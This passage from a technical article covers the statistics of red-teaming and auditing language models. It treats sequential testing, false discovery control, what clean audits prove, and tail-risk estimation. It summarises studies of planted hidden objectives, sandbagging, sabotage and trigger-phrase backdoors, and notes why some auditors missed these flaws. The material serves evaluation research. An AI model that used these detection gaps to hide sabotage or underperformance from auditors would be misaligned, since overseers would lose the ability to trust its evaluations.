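Zhou and colleagues discuss this problem for auditors who generate their own cases. A weak spot that such an auditor detects may affect a subgroup smaller than the minimum size, and a finding of no weak spots applies only to the population as the generator represents it. Zhou and colleagues recommend describing the audit in terms of the process that produced the cases.

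Drawing scenarios at random from logs of real conversations would restore the guarantee for ordinary use. The tester could still choose which subgroup to draw from, but could not invent scenarios. The guarantee would not cover attackers, whose conversations are rare in the logs, or any harm confined to a share of use below the minimum.

For attackers, a better hypothesis is about a fixed list of strategies or scenarios, such as "No strategy on this list works in more than 5% of runs." This doesn't require a reference population of users. It covers only what is on the list, but rejecting it shows that an attacker who used the list could succeed in more than 5% of runs.

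### Guarantees with a bandit as the tester

A bandit that counts each run as one pull fits this hypothesis well. The result of Sandoval and colleagues applies directly, so the test stays within its error limit under epsilon-greedy, UCB or Thompson sampling. The choice of rule affects only how quickly the evidence grows. They also give a UCB-like rule whose evidence, in the long run, grows as fast as if the tester had known the best arm from the start.

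Rejecting the hypothesis shows that *some* strategy works too often. To list which ones do, the tester keeps a separate total for each strategy and controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of the listed strategies that don't belong there. The *e-BH* procedure, from *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020), does this even when the totals depend on one another, as they do when a bandit divides its runs among the arms. With *K* strategies, it lists the *k* with the highest totals, where *k* is the largest number for which

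*k*-th highest total ≥ *K* / (α · *k*)

With 20 strategies and α = 5%, a strategy needs a total of at least 400 to be listed alone, but five strategies can be listed together if each has a total of at least 80. With the odds used earlier, five failures in ten runs give a total of 434.

*Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines this procedure with a version of Thompson sampling that favours hypotheses whose totals are growing quickly. The combined method stops testing strategies once they are on the list. In the paper's simulations, it needed fewer samples than dividing them evenly or always testing the unlisted hypothesis with the highest total. The tester can stop at any time and never has to remove a strategy from the list.

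### Guarantees with a tree search

If the target carries nothing over between branches of a tree search, each reply is a fresh draw given the history the target has read. The tester can therefore bet on each reply, whatever path the search takes. But the hypothesis must then be the strict one, which covers every possible history, including histories that only someone who can rewind the conversation would reach.

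The total must also include the branches that the search prunes. Suppose a search sends 20 messages on every turn and continues from one that produced a failure. Even if each reply has a 5% chance of failing, the search has a 26% chance of finding a path with three failures in its first three turns. The bets along that path multiply to 4³ = 64, well past 20, but only because this product leaves out the bets lost on pruned branches.

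A tree search is therefore better for generating hypotheses than for testing them. Once the search has found a conversation plan, the tester can set the betting total to 1 and bet on new runs of that plan.

### Guarantees with an adaptive item test

Testers usually use an adaptive item test to estimate a value, so they need a *confidence sequence*, the interval counterpart of an e-process. This is a range that the tester updates after every answer, with at least a 95% chance that *all* the ranges contain the true value. To build one, the tester runs an e-process against every possible value and keeps the values whose totals have stayed below 20. The ranges are wider than ordinary confidence intervals, by 67% after 100 observations with a formula that Ramdas and colleagues give for normally distributed data.

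Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, construct confidence sequences for a new model's average score on a fixed set of questions. The tester chooses which questions to ask using earlier models' results to help predict which ones the new model will get right. The confidence intervals remain valid even if the predictions are poor, but they narrow more slowly.

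Every question must have some chance of being chosen at each step. In one version of the method, the tester gives more weight to answers to questions it was unlikely to ask, as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does. An ordinary adaptive test always picks the most informative question, so it doesn't give every question a chance. Its usual standard error is also invalid if the tester stops when the results look good.

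Very uneven selection can also slow the test. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and the tester is checking whether the average score could be 90%. If the least likely question has a selection probability of 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the largest bet the tester may place on a higher score is 11 times smaller, so evidence accumulates much more slowly. On some of the datasets that Hsu and Shekhar tried, choosing questions uniformly at random beat the more adaptive rules. The items could also be scripted runs instead of questions.

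### When the tester invents its own hypotheses

A language model acting as the tester may also propose the patterns to test, such as "the target gives unsafe advice when the user claims to be a nurse". In November 2026, Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that 40% to 95% of such patterns reported by existing methods were false discoveries.

Their simplest remedy is to split the budget. The tester explores freely with one half, then uses the other half to test each proposed pattern on new queries and applies e-BH. This lowered the false discovery rate to around the 10% target but cut true discoveries by an average of 36%.

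The paper's own method, DISCO, made more true discoveries under the same guarantee. With e-BH, the tester has to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance, and setting it too high makes every discovery harder. DISCO uses the number actually tested. But the program that picks the next hypothesis can't read the target's replies, and receives only the broad band, out of several, that each total falls in. A red teamer who gets new ideas from the replies can't work under that restriction, so splitting the budget is more practical for adaptive conversations.

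## What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose *n* independent runs produce no failures. If each run had a probability *p* of failing, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the *rule of three*. After 300 clean runs the limit is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%.

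The limit holds only for the way the tester sampled. If the pharmacy chain from the earlier example asks its chatbot 300 random questions about orders and gets no false statements, the failure rate on order questions is at most about 1%, but the test puts no limit on the rate for questions about pets. If an adaptive tester completes 20 separate runs without a failure, the chance that the same tester would find one in its next run is at most 14%, though another tester might find one immediately. As with the auditor's hypothesis in the previous section, the conclusion depends on the tester as much as on the target. The Good–Turing estimate of unseen failure types doesn't help, because it is zero whenever no failures have been found, whether after 20 runs or 20,000.

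### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures a clean result by the likelihood ratio of "unsafe" to "acceptable". Take AdvBench, a common benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. A clean result on it limits the failure rate to 0.57%. But if the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or only 0.05%, the ratio is

(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77

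Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a 44% chance, only slightly less than before. If the rates were instead 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result would favour the lower one by 14 to 1. A clean benchmark result can therefore be good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

Kaur's arithmetic is correct, but one comparison is easy to misread. At a rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure in 520. Both results are evidence for a lower rate, so the clean result would not outweigh the failure. A model with a 1% rate fails about five times in 520 prompts and one with a 0.5% rate fails two or three times, so even a single failure favors the lower rate.

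For an adaptive search, let *q*₁ be the chance that a run finds a failure in an unsafe model and *q*₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. Then

evidence from a clean run = log₂[(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)] bits

One bit doubles the odds that the model is acceptable.

| Success against an unsafe model | Success against an acceptable model | Evidence per clean run | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
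| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 1 |

The attack success rate is the same in every row, so it can't tell us what a clean run is worth.

Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and that before testing the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. Release then makes sense only if the evidence favours "acceptable" by at least 100 to 1. Three clean runs of the tester in the first row would be enough, since they favour it by 729 to 1. A benchmark would need 9,204 clean prompts to separate a 0.1% rate from a 0.05% rate to the same standard.

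This comparison favours the adaptive search, because telling 0.1% from 0.05% is much harder than telling apart two models that fail 90% and 10% of the time. Kaur also chose the 90% and 10% figures for illustration, and they don't describe any real tester.

### What counts as one run

The odds multiply only if the runs are independent. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has completed one trial, not 100. A second trial has to start over with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

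Restarting the search may not be enough to make runs independent. Suppose that on every run an auditor catches the same 90% of unsafe models, misses the other 10%, and wrongly flags the same 10% of acceptable models. Five clean runs on one model then give 3.17 bits of evidence that it is acceptable, the same as the first run alone. Treating the runs as independent would wrongly give 15.85 bits, a likelihood ratio of 59,049 to 1.

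In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for flaws that researchers had planted in models that predict patients' outcomes, and found them in 69 of 72 runs. There were three runs on each of 24 flawed models, and the language model found 23 of the flaws every time and missed the other all three times. The sample size was therefore effectively 24, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate. If the 72 runs had been independent, the lower end would have been about 88%.

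Similar prompts cause a milder version of the problem. If prompts come in families of *m* and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of prompts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ)

With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats this formula as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

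### Testing the auditors on planted flaws

Researchers can estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀ by training some models to have a known flaw, mixing them with sound ones, and giving the whole set to auditors who don't know which are which. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early test of this kind, in which three of four teams of researchers found a model's hidden objective. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an automated agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel had found seven of ten planted behaviours.

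Four later studies used more models or included sound ones:

- Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, looked at fine-tuning, the extra training that customers can give a commercial model. An agent audited eight harmful and five harmless fine-tuned models, 20 times each for every set of tools, and gave each a risk score.
- Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of auditors five models. Two deliberately underperformed on tests. The other three were sound but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors.
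- Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two benign ones. Petri tested all five with about 700 seed instructions, and one researcher then had two hours to classify them.
- Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have one of 14 behaviours and not to admit it. An agent that knew there was something to find investigated each model 16 times with every tool and made ten guesses. One correct guess counted as success.

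| Auditor | Flawed models detected | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Egler and colleagues, all tools | 56.2% of audits | 1% of audits |
| Egler and colleagues, queries to the model only | 1.4% of audits | 1% of audits |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, researcher with agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 35.5% of audits | No sound models |
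| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% of audits | No sound models |

By the formula above, a clean audit with all of Egler and colleagues' tools gives 1.2 bits of evidence, enough to lower a 50% suspicion to 31%. A clean audit with queries alone gives less than 0.01 bits. Some of their harmful models misbehaved only after a trigger phrase or when addressed in a cipher, and an auditor who couldn't read the training data had little chance of guessing the phrase or cipher. Outside red teamers usually can't read the training data either, but those who can hold a conversation may do better than this auditing agent, which sent only single messages.

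The 56.2% detection rate is fragile. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of sound models, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows only one false alarm. Removing the tool for running code cut detection at that false-alarm rate to 4.2%, but made almost no difference at a 5% false-alarm rate (60.1% and 59.5%).

In the first phase of the test by Taylor and colleagues, the auditors flagged every model except one of the two that underperformed on purpose, so their only clean verdict was misleading. In a second phase, the auditors could also retrain the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues say that the numbers are too small to estimate detection rates.

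The audit by Treutlein and colleagues went much better. The researcher classified all five models correctly, which coin flips would achieve 3% of the time. But the three saboteur models had not been trained to hide what they did, and the agent on its own identified only one of them. It had obtained incriminating conversations from all three, but lost the evidence against the other two when it averaged its scores and summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. An audit can therefore report nothing even when its search has found evidence of sabotage.

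Detection also depends heavily on the flaw. With chat alone, the agent of Sheshadri and colleagues identified a hidden concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, it identified the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. These types differed only in how the researchers had trained the behaviour and its concealment. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), auditors who could only query a model were much better at finding planted biases that the model mentioned in its written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. A *q*₁ measured on models that reveal their flaws in this way will be too high for a model that doesn't, or for one that recognises the audit as a test.

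Auditors also need to test many models to get useful estimates of *q*₁ and *q*₀. Suppose they flag nine of ten flawed models and one of ten sound ones. The best estimates are 90% for *q*₁ and 10% for *q*₀, but the 95% intervals run from 55% to almost 100% and from almost 0% to 45%. If the true rates are 55% and 45%, a clean audit gives 0.3 bits of evidence that a model is sound, instead of 3.17. With 100 models of each kind and the same observed rates, it gives at least 2.2 bits across the 95% intervals.

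### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A tester with access to the model's weights can estimate a small failure probability without waiting for the failure to happen. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first shows how much ordinary testing misses. Llama 3.1 8B's most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when the model gave 10,000 random replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of them.

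With so many replies, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests at least once. The actual judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo 3 7B, so its false-alarm rate on that model's replies was probably below one in 50,000.

Drawing 10,000 replies to every request is expensive. *Importance sampling* draws them instead from an altered model that fails more often, and then corrects for the alteration. If *p*(*a*) is the probability that the target gives reply *a*, *q*(*a*) the probability that the altered model gives it, and *J*(*a*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

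*P*(failure) = E[ (*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)) · *J*(*a*) ], averaged over replies from *q*

Suppose the altered model fails in 30% of its replies, and each of those failures is 3,000 times less probable under the target. The target's failure rate is then 0.30 / 3,000, or 0.01%. If the tester sampled 500 replies from the target itself, there would be a 95% chance that all of them were harmless.

Angell and colleagues create the altered model by adding a vector to the target's activations to make harmful replies more likely. They adjust the vector's strength and blend the altered model with the original, because a model that differs too much from the target gives very uneven weights. Their method used 10 to 20 times fewer replies than direct sampling and produced matching estimates. BLOOM-WILT also pushes a target towards failure, but without this correction.

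The method works only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the target. If half the target's failures are of a kind that the altered model almost never produces, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error. Direct sampling can't check the smallest estimates, some of which are around five in a trillion, because 10,000 replies without a failure only show that the rate is probably below 0.03%.

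An accurate estimate of the failure rate for one message may also be a poor guide to the rate for a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the target's safeguards. The most effective rewording of one request raised the estimated failure rate of the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

They also used the estimates for some of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst failure rate among the rest, and the predictions were good. But rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups, which makes this easier than predicting the risk of entirely new requests.

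*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the failure rate for a single message without sampling error. Its program explores possible replies in order of probability and checks each completed reply. If the replies found to be safe have a total probability of 70% and those found to be unsafe have 2%, the failure rate must lie between 2% and 30%. Further exploration narrows the range. The method requires the target's token probabilities, and long replies can leave much of the probability unexplored.

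Conversations add another unknown. Importance sampling can in principle cover a whole run by multiplying the ratios for all its replies:

*P*(failure) = E[ Π (*p*(*a*ₜ | history) / *q*(*a*ₜ | history)) · *J*(run) ]

The user's next message depends on the model's reply, and the altered model gives different replies, so the tester needs a simulated user that can respond to whatever the altered model says. The same simulated user talks to both models, so its probabilities cancel out of the ratio, but they still determine which failure rate the method estimates. If the simulated user is more persistent than real users, even a precise estimate won't describe the failure rate with real users.

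The estimate can also become much noisier. If the ratio for one turn has a variance of 1, the product over ten independent turns has a variance of 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023. Angell and colleagues proposed the extension to conversations but tested only single messages.

### How small risks add up

If the next reply is safe with probability at least *s* after every history without a failure, then a conversation of *k* turns is safe throughout with probability at least *s*ᵏ.

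| Safety per turn | 10 turns | 50 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

*TRACE: Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure for Multi-Turn Safety* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also proves the reverse. If the chance of a failure is *at least* 0.1% on every turn until one occurs, at least 4.9% of 50-turn conversations will contain a failure.

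The figures in the table require the bound to hold on every turn, whatever the tester has done before. An average failure rate supports only a weaker claim. If 99.9% of replies in a population of 50-turn conversations are safe, at most 50 × 0.1% = 5% of those conversations can contain a failure. This limit doesn't cover an adaptive tester's conversations, because the tester steers towards histories in which the target is weakest, where the chance of failure may be far above 0.1%.

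For a fixed population, testing whole conversations is simpler than testing single replies and takes no more messages. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 clean replies to show that at least 99.9% of replies are safe. Showing that at least 95% of whole conversations are safe takes 59 clean runs of 50 turns, or 2,950 messages, and requires no assumption about how the turns affect one another.

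### Bounds that try to cover every conversation

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* seeks a guarantee against the worst messages a tester could send. The tester can choose each message based on the conversation so far, but only from versions of a reference message that differ by a few characters (five in the main experiments). If *p* is the lowest chance of a safe reply over all safe histories and all permitted messages, the basic bound is that all replies in a *k*-turn conversation are safe with probability at least *p*ᵏ.

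The paper tries to improve on this by grouping similar histories into *modes* and multiplying the chances of staying safe within and between modes along the worst route. This can help only if the tester can't quickly reach the mode where the target is weakest.

The other improvement assumes *safety persistence*, which means that on each turn, with probability at least β, the conversation stays safe and keeps a fixed share of its distance from the unsafe region. The resulting bound, βᵏ, can't be better than *p*ᵏ, because every turn that meets the persistence condition is also a safe turn, so *p* is at least as large as β. The paper states that βᵏ is better whenever β is greater than *p*, but its own definitions rule that case out. Any apparent gain from persistence alone must come from errors in estimating β and *p*.

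For GPT-4o, the combined method gave a bound of 55% over five turns and 32% over ten. The basic method gave 44% over five turns. For Llama 2 7B, the combined method gave 36% over five turns and 2% over twenty. In the experiments, the models stayed safe more often than these bounds. For example, GPT-4o stayed safe throughout 62% of ten-turn runs against scripted conversations that escalated step by step.

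The word "certified" overstates these bounds. The theorem requires the worst case over all histories, but the experiments estimated it from about 100 samples per mode, which can easily miss the worst case. Even for typical cases, 100 clean samples support a per-turn safety of only 97%, which compounds to 22% over 50 turns.

The guarantee stops applying once an adaptive tester writes its own message, because the theorem covers only small edits to the reference messages. The paper acknowledges this and notes that the escalating conversations did not break the bounds even though they went beyond such edits. But those conversations followed fixed scripts with a few altered characters, so they provide little evidence about a tester that reacts to replies.

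The bound in *Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure for Multi-Turn Safety* doesn't restrict the wording of messages. It concerns a model trained on single harmful requests and limits the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation:

expected unsafe replies ≤ [1 − ρ · (1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] · *B* + *L*

*B* is the risk the model would have had without this training, in the histories that an attack reaches. A share ρ of that risk is in histories that match a training example. Training reduced the risk on those examples by a factor of at least e^Δ, and the factor e^(2ε) allows for differences between an example and a real conversation. *L* is any risk that training added elsewhere. If ρ is 80%, e^Δ is 100 and e^(2ε) is 4, the limit is 23% of *B*, plus *L*.

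All these quantities depend on which histories the attack reaches. A tester that finds a new route through histories unlike any training example lowers ρ and may raise *L*, so each new way of testing requires recalculating the limit.
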